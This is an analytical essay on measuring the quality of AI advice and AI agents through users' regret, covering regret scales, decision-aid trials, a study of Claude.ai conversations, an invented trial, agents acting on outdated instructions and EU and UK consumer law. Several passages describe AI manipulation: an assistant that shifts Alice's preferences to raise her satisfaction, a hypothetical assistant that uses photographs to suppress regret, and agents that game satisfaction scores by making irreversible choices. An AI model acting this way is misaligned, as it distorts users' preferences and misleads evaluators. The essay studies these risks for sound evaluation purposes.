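In A, Mara thinks she made a sensible bet that has hurt her. In C, nothing bad has happened, but she wants to live somewhere else. She scores 45 in both cases. There is no standard cutoff, but *People Living with Chronic Pain Experience a High Prevalence of Decision Regret* notes that researchers commonly treat scores above 25 as important regret, so Mara would have important regret in both. Her separate answers are more informative than the total, because her answer on whether the decision was wise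 comes close to judging it by what she knew when she made it, while her answer on whether it did harm depends on what happened afterwards.

The evidence that the scale is reliable is mixed. Cronbach's alpha, a common check, is higher when people's answers to different items correlate, and has a maximum of 1. *Assessing decision regret in caregivers of deceased German people with cancer* reports an alpha of at least 0.80 in the original validation, but the researchers who did that validation didn't test whether patients gave the same answers a second time. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2020) tested this in a study of 704 patients, *Psychometric Evaluation of the Chinese Version of the Decision Regret Scale*, and found an acceptable agreement of 0.71, with an alpha of 0.74. In *Decision‐Making Readiness and Its Influencing Factors Among Lung Cancer Patients Receiving Chemotherapy*, alpha was only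 0.40. One possible reason for a low alpha is that patients feel differently about the decision and its result, as Mara does in A, where her answers range from 0 to 100.

Many patients also report no regret, which makes improvement hard to detect. *Do patients regret having in-office vocal fold injections for glottic insufficiency?* reports that 61 per cent of 136 patients had no regret. The median regret score was 0 and the mean was about 10, so even a perfect adviser could have lowered the mean by only about 10 points.

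### Better decisions without less regret

The most useful test of regret as a measure comes from trials of patient decision aids. These are leaflets, videos or programs that set out the options, give the evidence on each, and help patients work out what matters to them. A good assistant would do much the same for Mara.

*Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (2024), a Cochrane review, combined 209 randomised trials with 107,698 participants. Compared with usual care, decision aids raised patients' knowledge by about 12 points out of 100. They also made patients nearly twice as likely to judge the risks accurately, and probably 1.75 times as likely to choose an option that fitted their informed values. Decision aids therefore led to much better decisions by the ex ante standard.

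Decision aids hardly changed regret. In the 22 trials that measured it, with 3,707 participants, average regret was 1.23 points lower with a decision aid (95 per cent confidence interval from 3.05 lower to 0.59 higher). The review rates this as high-certainty evidence of no difference.

The result doesn't show that regret is unrelated to the quality of a decision. If a decision aid leads ten patients in a hundred to an option that suits them better, and each has 20 points less regret as a result, the average falls by only 2 points, which is inside the interval. Well-informed patients may also know more about what they gave up, which would increase their regret. But a trial that measured only regret would have shown no benefit, despite the gains in knowledge and fit. A developer who evaluates an assistant by regret alone could miss its benefits in the same way.

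Regret can also follow a decision that everyone made with care. In *When a Patient Regrets Having Undergone a Carefully and Jointly Considered Treatment Plan*, Selby, Aquina and Pawlik discuss a woman who chose a mastectomy to avoid radiotherapy and later wished she had chosen the less disfiguring surgery with radiation. Her physician might take her regret as a sign that they had decided poorly together, but Selby and colleagues advise looking at how patient and physician reached the decision. This advice applies the ex ante standard again, and her regret alone can't show whether the decision met it.

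Regret data are hard to interpret partly because researchers haven't agreed on what they are measuring. Joseph-Williams, Edwards and Elwyn (2011), in *The importance and complexity of regret in the measurement of 'good' decisions*, reviewed 32 articles, of which 10 developed a regret scale and 22 used an existing one. They concluded that none of the scales measured regret comprehensively, and that researchers needed to be clearer about why they were measuring it. *Decisional Regret in Female Oncofertility Decision Making* describes two sources of regret that a single score can mix together. People may blame themselves for deciding badly, or they may know that another choice would have turned out better.

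Regret scores still provide some information. In *Psychometric evaluation of a decision quality instrument for medication decisions*, patients with depression who received the treatment they preferred had significantly less regret. Scores can be more informative when people are asked before they know the outcome. *Regret on Choice of Colorectal Cancer Screening Modality* measured regret before participants had their screening results, so their regret was more likely to concern how they had decided. An evaluator could similarly ask Mara a month after she accepts, while remote work is still secure, and again after a year.

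### What users say to the assistant

Conversations can provide information that scores lack, because users sometimes explain why they regret a choice. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain did the research at Anthropic, which makes Claude. To protect users' privacy, language models classified the conversations and summarised common patterns. On a test set, over 95 per cent of the model's severity ratings were within one level of a human's.

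The study was about disempowerment, which covers false beliefs, value judgements that aren't the user's own, and actions that don't fit the user's values. The study used regret as a sign that such an action had taken place. It counted a case only if the user had taken a specific action because of the AI's guidance, and had also expressed regret or resentment or recognised that the action didn't reflect their own judgement or values. A user who sent an email the AI wrote and says it backfired would count, but a user who says only that they made a terrible decision last week would not.

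Such cases made up 0.018 per cent of conversations, about 270 in the whole sample. In one group of about 50, users had sent partners, former partners or relatives messages that the AI had drafted or coached. Many regretted it immediately and felt the words weren't theirs. Conversations in which users had adopted false beliefs were more common, at 0.048 per cent. In the group of such conversations that the paper describes, most users still held the belief and expressed no regret, although many had acted on it by ending relationships or cancelling subscriptions. Counting regrets would therefore have missed most of the harm in that group.

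The 0.018 per cent figure is a share of all conversations, about 40 per cent of which were about software development, so it is not the share of advice that people regret. The rule also excludes informed choices that turned out badly, so it would leave out Mara in A if she had weighed the advice for herself. It excludes regret about a mere factual error too, which might leave out B. In D, Mara has no regret to express.

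Transcripts also omit the regrets of people who don't come back. Sharma and colleagues looked at each conversation separately, so they could count a regret only if the user expressed it in the same conversation. Mara accepts the house in March and regrets it the following spring, when she may be using a different assistant. If only one in fifty users with regrets returned to the original conversation to express them, the true rate would be 50 times higher, or 0.9 per cent. Nobody knows the right multiplier, and the researchers treat their figures as a likely lower bound.

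The study also compared these patterns with user ratings, using a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations marked with a thumbs up or down. The share of thumbs up was above average in conversations with a moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of distortion, and in those where users had actually adopted false beliefs. It was well below average where users had acted on the AI's guidance and regretted it. Users thus seem to rate conversations lower when they notice harm, but they may rate harmful conversations higher when they don't notice it.

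This comparison is limited because people choose whether to leave a rating, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different answer. Changes over time are hard to interpret for similar reasons. The share of worrying conversations in the rated set rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but Sharma and colleagues couldn't tell how much of this was due to new models, different users or a greater willingness to confide in the AI.

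### Why people report too much regret or too little

Hindsight bias can inflate regret. Once remote work has ended, Mara may feel that she should have predicted it, and blame herself or the assistant for a risk that was reasonable at the time. The experiments on outcome bias suggest that telling her the original odds wouldn't fully prevent this.

People may also regret a bad result more when they chose to rely on an AI. *Would I regret being different?* (Kornowicz, Pape and Thommes, 2025) asked 245 people in Britain to imagine being a new consultant who needs help with a report. The consultant asks a senior analyst in some versions and an AI tool in others, and the client is always disappointed. Participants then filled in the Decision Regret Scale as if they were the consultant.

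Choosing the AI raised regret by 0.89 on a scale from 1 to 5, while going against what colleagues or the boss usually did raised it by only 0.25. When using AI was normal in the office, the extra regret from choosing it fell from 1.14 to about 0.62. Kornowicz and colleagues also found that people blame technology less than they blame a human expert. A consultant who had used the AI was more likely to regret the choice than one who had asked the analyst and could blame the analyst.

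On the usual scale of 0 to 100, an effect of 0.89 is about 22 points. If one user in five had such a disappointing result and the others felt no difference, average regret would be about 4.4 points higher with an AI adviser. This is more than the largest reduction in the Cochrane interval for decision aids. A company that compared an AI adviser with a human one by regret scores could therefore prefer the human even if both gave the same advice. But the participants were imagining a choice the researchers had made for them, so the effect in real decisions may be smaller or larger.

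Asking people whether they regret a decision can make them regret it. *Unexpected outcomes of measuring decision regret* (2022) reports that a breast cancer patient working with researchers on a study of shared decisions began to feel regret when they asked about it.

Other influences lower reported regret. Someone who can't easily leave a house has a reason to dwell on its good points. If Mara in A comes to say that the house is worth 45 without remote work, rather than 20, her loss falls from 40 to 15. She may be making excuses for her choice, or she may have grown to like the place. We can't tell which from her score alone. If she refused to swap the house for the flat at no cost, that would show that she now prefers the house, but not how she came to prefer it.

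Delegating a decision might also reduce regret, since people can feel less responsible for it. *Decision avoidance and post-decision regret* (2023), a meta-analysis, combined 59 estimates from 13 papers on delegating, postponing and otherwise avoiding decisions. Regret averaged 0.23 standard deviations lower when people avoided decisions, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The paper concludes that sticking with the status quo can reduce regret, while the effect of delegating remains unclear. Evaluators therefore have no reliable figure for adjusting regret data to account for delegation.

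The timing of a survey can favour one kind of advice over another. According to research cited in *The use of the Decision Regret Scale in non-clinical contexts*, people more often recall regretting things they did when asked about the past week, and things they didn't do when asked about the past year. An assistant that encourages people to act might therefore look worse than a cautious one in an early survey and better in a late one.

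Developers could avoid the wait by asking users how much they expect to regret a choice, but this prediction, like a rating given at acceptance, relies on beliefs that may be wrong. In variant B, Mara expects an average loss of 8 from the house, when the evidence supports 20. She may also overestimate or underestimate how bad a given loss would feel.

Finally, many people don't answer surveys. *Regret and Therapeutic Decisions in Multiple Sclerosis Care* lists three surveys of health professionals' regret, with response rates of 31.2, 22.5 and 16.8 per cent. If a quarter of an assistant's users reply and a fifth of them report regret, the true share could be anywhere from 5 to 80 per cent, depending on how many of the other users feel regret. The usual practice of reporting 20 per cent assumes that regret is equally common among people who reply and people who don't.

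### A trial with invented numbers

A randomised trial can avoid some of these problems. In an example with invented numbers, two thousand people with Mara's original preferences are choosing between a house and a flat. Half of them, picked at random, get the assistant.

Before anyone uses the AI, people in both groups score each home twice, once assuming they will work remotely and once assuming they won't. They answer the same questions when they choose a home and again a year later, when they also report any regret. Analysts who don't know what happened afterwards estimate how likely each person was to keep working remotely, using only the evidence that existed on the day of the choice.

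In each group, the evidence supports a probability of 0.8 for 800 people and 0.5 for the other 200. The assistant tells all 1,000 of its users 0.8, and they all take the house. Without the assistant, 500 people take the house, 400 from the larger subgroup and 100 from the smaller, and the rest take the flat. A year in a house shifts one person in ten to the tastes Mara has in C. Suppose that people feel regret only if they lose at least 25 by their later preferences. People who take the flat then feel no regret, because they lose at most 20.

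To sort the regrets, the evaluator first repeats the test for a preference change, asking whether the user would still choose the house given today's facts and her original preferences. If she would, her regret comes from a change in preferences. If she wouldn't, the evaluator asks whether the house was the better choice on the evidence she could have had at the time. If it was, she had bad luck, and if it wasn't, she had wrong information.

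| Cause of regret | With the assistant | Without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad luck | 160 | 80 | 80 |
| Wrong information | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Preference change | 74 | 37 | 37 |
| Total | 334 | 167 | 167 |

The assistant doubled the number of regrets, but bad luck accounts for nearly half of the increase. In each group, 260 people lost remote work, but more of the assistant's users regret their choice because more of them took the house, which was a good bet for most of them. By their original preferences, the assistant's users average 64.4 and the others 62.2, so the assistant did more good than harm.

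The 50 extra regrets from wrong information point to a fault. With the right figures, the assistant would have recommended the flat to 200 of its users, and the average would have been 66.4. But regret reveals only part of this fault. The assistant gave 200 people the wrong probability. Of these, 100 lost remote work and regret the house, and another 10 regret it because their tastes changed. The other 90 are content, and only the analysts' estimates show that the assistant misinformed them too.

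The 37 extra regrets from preference change may or may not be a fault, depending on whether the assistant could have foreseen the change and how much weight the later preferences deserve. The trial does show that access to the assistant changed some people's tastes. In the assistant group, 100 people came to prefer the town, compared with 50 in the other group. Because access was assigned at random, the evaluator can attribute the difference to the assistant, but can't tell which 50 people would otherwise have kept their old tastes.

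Some cases have two causes. Of the 260 assistant users who lost remote work, 26 also changed their tastes, but the sorting questions put them under bad luck or wrong information. Counting them as preference changes would raise the preference-change count from 74 to 100, so an honest report would give both figures.

Suppose the assistant also shows its users photographs that permanently raise their score for the house by 30, whatever happens to their jobs. Someone who loses remote work now values the house at 50 and the flat at 60, a difference too small to cause regret. Someone whose tastes shifted but who kept remote work values the house at 80 and the flat at 75. The number of people who regret their choice falls from 334 to at most 26, the ones whose jobs and tastes both changed. That is far below the 167 in the group without the assistant. An evaluator who looked only at regret would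 recommend the photographs, even though people are no better off by their original preferences.

The repeated scores would reveal them, because under the same circumstances the assistant's users would give the house 30 points more than the other group. The comparison also helps with putting earlier and later scores on one scale. If everyone starts using higher numbers for the same opinion over the year, this affects both groups alike. The comparison doesn't help if the assistant itself changes how people use the numbers.

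A real trial would need to be large. With 1,000 people in each group, the difference in regrets from wrong information is 5 percentage points, give or take about 2.3. With 100 in each, the margin would be about 7 points, and researchers could easily miss the fault. Missing replies would also distort the result. If 80 per cent of those with regrets answered the survey but only 40 per cent of the rest did, true regret rates of 33 and 17 per cent would appear as 50 and 29. A third group could receive the same recommendations from a human adviser, to show how much of the regret comes from having relied on an AI.

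The design works best for a single decision such as choosing a home. With a service that people use every day, the group without access may already have changed through using it. Rafieian and Zuo simulated this with film-rating data in *Personalization, Algorithmic Dependence, and Learning*. Simulated users who always followed the recommender ended up with better films than users who explored on their own, but they learned less about their own tastes and chose worse when the recommender was unavailable. If an evaluator measured how badly such users chose without the recommender, it would get credit for solving a problem that it had partly caused. The comparison group should therefore be people who have never relied on the service, though they may be hard to find. Rafieian and Zuo also found that making the recommender unavailable at random for a small share of the time let users learn almost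 as much as those who explored on their own, and only slightly lowered the quality of what they watched.

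## AI agents that keep acting after the user's mind has changed

An adviser recommends something once and the user does the rest, whereas an agent keeps making choices long after the user gave the instruction. Suppose Mara authorises her assistant in March to buy the house. It makes an offer, orders a survey, pays a deposit and books the movers. Each of these is a separate decision, so the ex ante standard, which scores the options by what is known and wanted at the time, applies again at every step.

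Suppose that in May, just before the deposit is due, Mara's employer announces a review of remote work, and the evidence now supports a probability of only 0.5. The house is down to 50 and the flat is still at 60, but pulling out also has a cost, c, in fees and lost time. With p as the probability that remote work continues, the agent should stop if

60 − c > 80p + 20(1 − p), or p < (40 − c)/60

If the loss from pulling out is equivalent to 5 points, the limit is 0.58 and the agent should stop. If the loss is equivalent to 15 points, the limit is 0.42 and the agent should carry on, even though it would be wrong to start buying the house now. The money already spent on the survey doesn't count, because Mara can't get it back either way. In the first case, an agent that pays the deposit because the house led by 8 in March is making a bad decision, even though its earlier decision was good.

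The agent can still stop the purchase in May, so it is responsible for more of what goes wrong. This weakens the argument for ignoring results. But if the employer ends remote work the day after the sale goes through, that is still bad luck.

### When the agent should ask

A change in Mara's tastes is harder to notice than a change at her employer. She may have started reading listings for flats and forgotten that the agent is still working. The agent could treat her reading as evidence that her tastes have changed, or ask her.

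An agent should ask more readily before a step that is hard to undo. Let r be the probability that the user now has the later tastes of variant C, under which the flat is worth 25 points more than the house, and suppose an interruption loses her 1 point. If the next step is final, going ahead without asking loses her 25r points on average, so the agent should ask when r is above 4 per cent. If she could undo the step later at a loss of 5 points, going ahead loses her only 5r points on average, so the agent should ask only when r is above 20 per cent.

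Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) recommends something similar. Its *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026) describes an imaginary shopping and finance agent that alerts users before high-impact or irreversible decisions and must get confirmation for high-risk actions. Asking users to confirm every action would be no safer, because someone who gets thirty requests a day will probably stop reading them.

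### Alice's diet

Asking doesn't help if the user has told the agent in advance to ignore her answer. Carroll and colleagues open their paper with such a case. Alice, who has health problems, asks her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to disregard that instruction and help her order fast food.

The case for following the earlier instruction is that Alice expected this to happen. People give such instructions because they expect to be tempted, and an instruction they can cancel as soon as they are tempted works only when they don't need it. Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens safely, and told them to ignore him if he begged to be released. Gamblers do the same when they use a panic button to lock themselves out of their betting accounts.

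The case for following Alice's later instruction is that she should decide what she eats and be able to withdraw an instruction she gave. She didn't know everything when she gave the earlier one, either. Since then, she may have had good test results or decided that living longer isn't worth a diet of steamed vegetables. Also, if an assistant may overrule its user because of something she once said, she will find it very hard to correct an instruction it misunderstood.

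Neither argument wins in every case. Much depends on what Alice originally said, why she is asking now, and whether the new wish lasts. "Refuse any future requests" clearly covers tonight's burger, while "help me eat better" doesn't. If her doctor has told her the diet is no longer necessary, the earlier Alice would probably agree to drop it. If she is just hungry late at night, this is exactly the situation she wanted protection from. A request she repeats on three calm mornings is better evidence of a settled preference than one she makes outside a burger bar.

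The assistant's role in changing the user's mind also matters. Carroll and colleagues continue the story with an assistant trained to maximise Alice's future satisfaction. It learns that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than constantly encouraging good habits, so it supports her unhealthy eating, and she ends up truly satisfied. The assistant induced this preference change, so her request for fast food is weak evidence that it should order the food.

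The assistant often can't tell a craving from a considered change of mind, but it can wait before acting. Suppose that, by Alice's settled preferences, granting a request that comes from a craving loses her 10 points, refusing a considered request also loses her 10, and waiting loses her 2 in either case. If g is the probability that the request comes from a craving, granting it loses 10g points on average and refusing it loses 10(1 − g). Waiting loses the fewest points when g is between 0.2 and 0.8.

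Agreeing on the delay beforehand would be better still. When Alice sets the rule, the assistant could ask how she wants to cancel it if she changes her mind, and she might choose a day's notice. British gambling sites already do something similar with deposit limits, letting customers lower them at once but making them wait at least 24 hours for an increase.

An assistant's refusal is also much weaker than the ropes that held Ulysses, because Alice can order the burger herself. That makes a wrongful refusal less serious, but it also means the assistant can't protect her much. A refusal matters more when the agent controls something she can't easily reach, such as a locked savings account.

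### The dispute over advance directives

Philosophers have argued about a more serious version of this problem. An advance directive states what medical care a person wants if she later becomes unable to decide. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), Ronald Dworkin discusses Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease who seems remarkably happy. Suppose that years earlier she had signed a directive refusing treatment for any other life-threatening illness if she developed dementia, and that she now has pneumonia, which antibiotics would probably cure.

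Dworkin would follow the directive. He distinguishes experiential interests, such as enjoying music or a sandwich, from critical interests, which concern what makes a life good as a whole. Margo still has experiential interests but can no longer form a view about her critical interests, so he thinks respecting her autonomy means following the decision she made when she was able to make it.

Rebecca Dresser objected in *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995) that following Margo's directive sacrifices the interests of the woman she is now. People who sign directives often know little about what life with dementia is like, and Margo can't revise hers in light of what she has since experienced. Many people also care less than Dworkin supposes about giving their lives an overall shape. Dresser would therefore weigh Margo's present interests, which favour the antibiotics, against the directive.

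Pettigrew (2023), in *Dementia, decision-making, and changing selves*, is closer to Dresser. He finds it plausible that dementia makes people's beliefs about consequences less reliable, but less plausible that it makes their desires less legitimate. He therefore thinks carers should help a person find ways to reach her own goals, and be very slow to impose goals she doesn't share. He draws on twenty years of helping to run a club for adults with learning disabilities, where nobody is tempted to measure members against an earlier, more capable self.

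Pettigrew allows that if a person's earlier selves made sacrifices to build up an estate, they may have some claim over who inherits it. Such a claim is harder to find when a lifelong vegetarian with dementia asks for meat, or a lifelong atheist asks for a priest. The vegetarian's earlier selves may have given up some pleasure to live morally, but Pettigrew doubts that this obliges the later self to go on doing so.

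Unlike Margo, Alice can still think about her life as a whole. Under Dworkin's argument, the earlier decision has authority only once a person has lost that ability, and patients can normally revoke a directive while they remain competent. So even Dworkin's view gives Alice's assistant little support, unless a craving counts as a brief loss of competence. That may be true of some addictions, but it seems exaggerated for a craving for burgers.

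Pettigrew's distinction between beliefs and desires is more useful for an assistant. Alice may have forgotten how ill she felt in the spring, or may believe that this is her first lapse when it is her fifth this month. The assistant can tell her the facts and remind her of her reasons for the rule. If she still wants the food after hearing this and waiting out the delay she agreed to, it would be inaccurate to call her confused.

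### Paying to keep options open

Since an agent can't always know whether its user will change her mind, it should consider what a change would cost her. Suppose Mara's agent books a hotel near the village for the week of the move. A refundable room costs 30 more than a non-refundable one, and it saves 200 if her plans change. It is worth buying if

200 × P(change) > 30

so the chance of a change has to exceed 15 per cent. It makes no difference whether the change would come from her employer, a wrong estimate or new tastes, as long as it would lead her to cancel.

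An evaluator should grade the agent on this judgement, not on whether Mara cancelled. If the evidence put the chance of cancelling at 25 per cent, the refundable room was the right choice, even though three in four customers will pay an extra 30 for a refund option they don't use. Over 1,000 such bookings, refundable rooms cost an extra 30,000 and save 50,000. The cheaper room was the right choice if the chance was 5 per cent, even for a customer who cancels and loses 200.

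If the evaluator marked it down for cancellations instead, the agent could improve its score by booking rooms that nobody can cancel.

*A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"* (1979), by the economist David Kreps, explains in general terms why people want to keep options open. In Kreps's model, a person first chooses a menu and later picks one item from it. A menu would be worth exactly as much to her as its best item if she knew what she would want later, but when she doesn't know, she may prefer a menu with both a house and a flat to one with either alone.

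Kreps's theorem has two main conditions. Adding options never makes a menu worse, and if adding some options to a menu brings no benefit, adding them to a larger menu that contains it brings none either. Someone whose preferences over menus meet these conditions chooses as if she were maximising

V(M) = Σ_s max over x in M of u(x, s)

where M is the menu, each s is a way her tastes might turn out, and u(x, s) is the value of item x given those tastes. The maximum comes inside the sum because she will choose after finding out what she wants.

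Being able to move to the flat is worth 25 points to Mara if her tastes shift as in C, and nothing if they don't. If a lease that lets her leave early costs the equivalent of 5 points, it is worth having when the chance of that shift is above 20 per cent.

Alice violates Kreps's first condition because she prefers a menu without burgers. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, in *Temptation and Self-Control* (2001), model people like her, who may prefer a smaller menu because resisting temptation takes effort or because they might give in. An agent should therefore treat reversibility as an advantage only if the user wants the option to change course. Someone who asks for help sticking to an exercise plan may be better off with a gym membership that is hard to cancel.

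Being able to undo a choice can also make people less content with it. In *Decisions and Revisions* (2002), Daniel Gilbert and Jane Ebert had photography students make two prints and give one up. Some students could swap the prints over the next few days, and others could not. Those who could swap liked their chosen print less than those who couldn't, although people asked to predict their feelings didn't expect the option to matter. One explanation is that people look for the good points of something once they are stuck with it.

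If the refundable room reduces Mara's enjoyment by an amount worth 10 on average, it has to save her 40 rather than 30, and the threshold rises modestly, from 15 to 20 per cent. The agent can reduce the effect by mentioning the cancellation deadline once instead of asking her every morning whether she wants to reconsider. The finding is a bigger problem for evaluators who rely on satisfaction scores, because an agent could raise its scores by making choices that users can't reverse.

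### The legal right to change one's mind

The law sometimes lets people undo a purchase even when nobody did anything wrong. Under *Directive 2011/83/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2011), European consumers generally have 14 days to withdraw from a contract made at a distance or away from the trader's premises. They don't have to give a reason, and they pay only limited costs, such as the cost of returning the goods.

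De Smedt explains in *New EU rules on withdrawing from online contracts* that online traders have also had to provide a prominent "withdrawal button" since 19 June 2026. The button must remain available throughout the withdrawal period, according to the text in Better Regulation's *Article 11a Exercise of the right of withdrawal from distance contracts* (2023). The consumer gives her name, identifies the contract, says where to send the confirmation, and then presses a second button to confirm the withdrawal.

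The right has limits that matter for agents. A law firm's summary on Mondaq lists certain hotel bookings, bespoke goods and perishable goods among the exclusions, so Mara may be able to cancel only if she pays for the refundable room. The directive also doesn't cover buying a house or renting a home. The 14-day period is long enough for a mood to pass, but too short to help people whose tastes change over a year.

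For services, the 14-day cancellation period normally starts on the day of the contract. If an agent signs Mara up for broadband on the 1st and she first notices the charge on the 20th, she has lost the right to cancel before even considering it. An agent that buys without asking should therefore tell the user the same day, and send a reminder before the period ends if it has reason to think the user has changed their mind.

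### What authorities say about purchases by agents

On 11 November 2026, the European Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act with rules for software that makes contracts on a consumer's behalf. Parliament and Council still have to take positions, and the rules would apply 12 months after the act enters into force, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026).

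The law firm William Fry's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026) describes the main provision, Article 26 of the proposed act. When consumers first use an agent, they would have to choose whether to confirm every contract, only contracts that meet criteria they set, or none. They could change this choice at any time, so their latest choice would decide how much the agent may do alone. The recitals, which explain the proposal's aims, add that using an agent doesn't waive consumer rights, even when the agent acts fully autonomously. If Mara's agent bought her a desk online without asking, she could still return it because she no longer liked it.

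CIOtrends' *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act* reports that the criteria could include a maximum price or a time limit on the choice. A time limit is a simple way to keep an agent from acting on old instructions. If Mara's authorisation in March had expired after six weeks, the agent would have had to ask her again before paying the deposit in May.

If the agent's provider is paid for proposing a contract, or has a conflict of interest with the merchant, the agent would have to disclose this and get confirmation, whatever level of autonomy the user had chosen. The law firm Bristows, cited by CIOtrends, thinks it is still unclear whether this rule covers a commission paid only after a completed sale, or a shop's own agent. Those are common ways to pay for an agent, so the answers will greatly affect how many agents the rule covers.

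The proposal responds to a real gap. CERRE's *Agentic AI and consumer protection* had already called on policymakers to clarify whether contracts made through AI agents are valid. According to *Paper Calls for Digital Fairness Act to Regulate Agentic AI*, the legal scholar Christoph Busch has argued that agents need standard interfaces for cancelling and withdrawing as well as buying. Without them, an agent might buy Mara a desk in seconds, but she would have to find the withdrawal button herself.

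In Britain, the CMA holds that consumer law applies whether a person or an AI makes the decision. Its guidance for businesses, *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), makes a business responsible if an agent it uses does something illegal. The CMA's safeguards for a hypothetical shopping agent include clear liability when the agent acts outside the customer's instructions. But an agent that pays Mara's deposit in May has stayed within her instructions, even though she might no longer give them.

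### What is known about agents that buy and book

There is little evidence from real purchases. The CMA found in March 2026 that consumers mostly encountered agents with narrow tasks, such as early shopping agents that search, compare and begin simple actions with the user's confirmation. It warned of errors and limited reliability, but gave no rates for errors or returns.

In the *Operator System Card* (January 2025), OpenAI reported testing an early version of its browsing agent, without safeguards, on 100 tasks such as shopping and managing email. The agent made 13 mistakes, 5 of them irreversible or potentially serious, including ordering the wrong food. OpenAI then trained it to ask before actions such as buying a product or sending an email. In a test with 607 tasks, it asked in 92 per cent of the cases where it should have.

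An agent's chance of missing a necessary request grows with the number of steps it takes. If it missed 8 per cent of these requests independently, the chance of missing at least one of ten would be 1 − 0.92¹⁰, or about 57 per cent. These figures come from an early system and probably overstate the errors of current ones. Still, an agent that rarely makes a mistake at any one step can be likely to make one over a long task.

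Some errors by shopping agents would never lead to a return. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) had AI models shop in a mock online store and found that moving a product to a different position on the page changed how often the models bought it. The effect differed between models. A user who receives a decent desk has no reason to suspect that a better one was lower on the page, so she keeps it.

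The most direct evidence about changed minds is still the experiment with simulated households described earlier, in which some agents relied on outdated memories instead of asking. A similar test for purchasing agents could change the user's wishes between the order and the cancellation deadline, and record whether the agent checks with the user in time to cancel.
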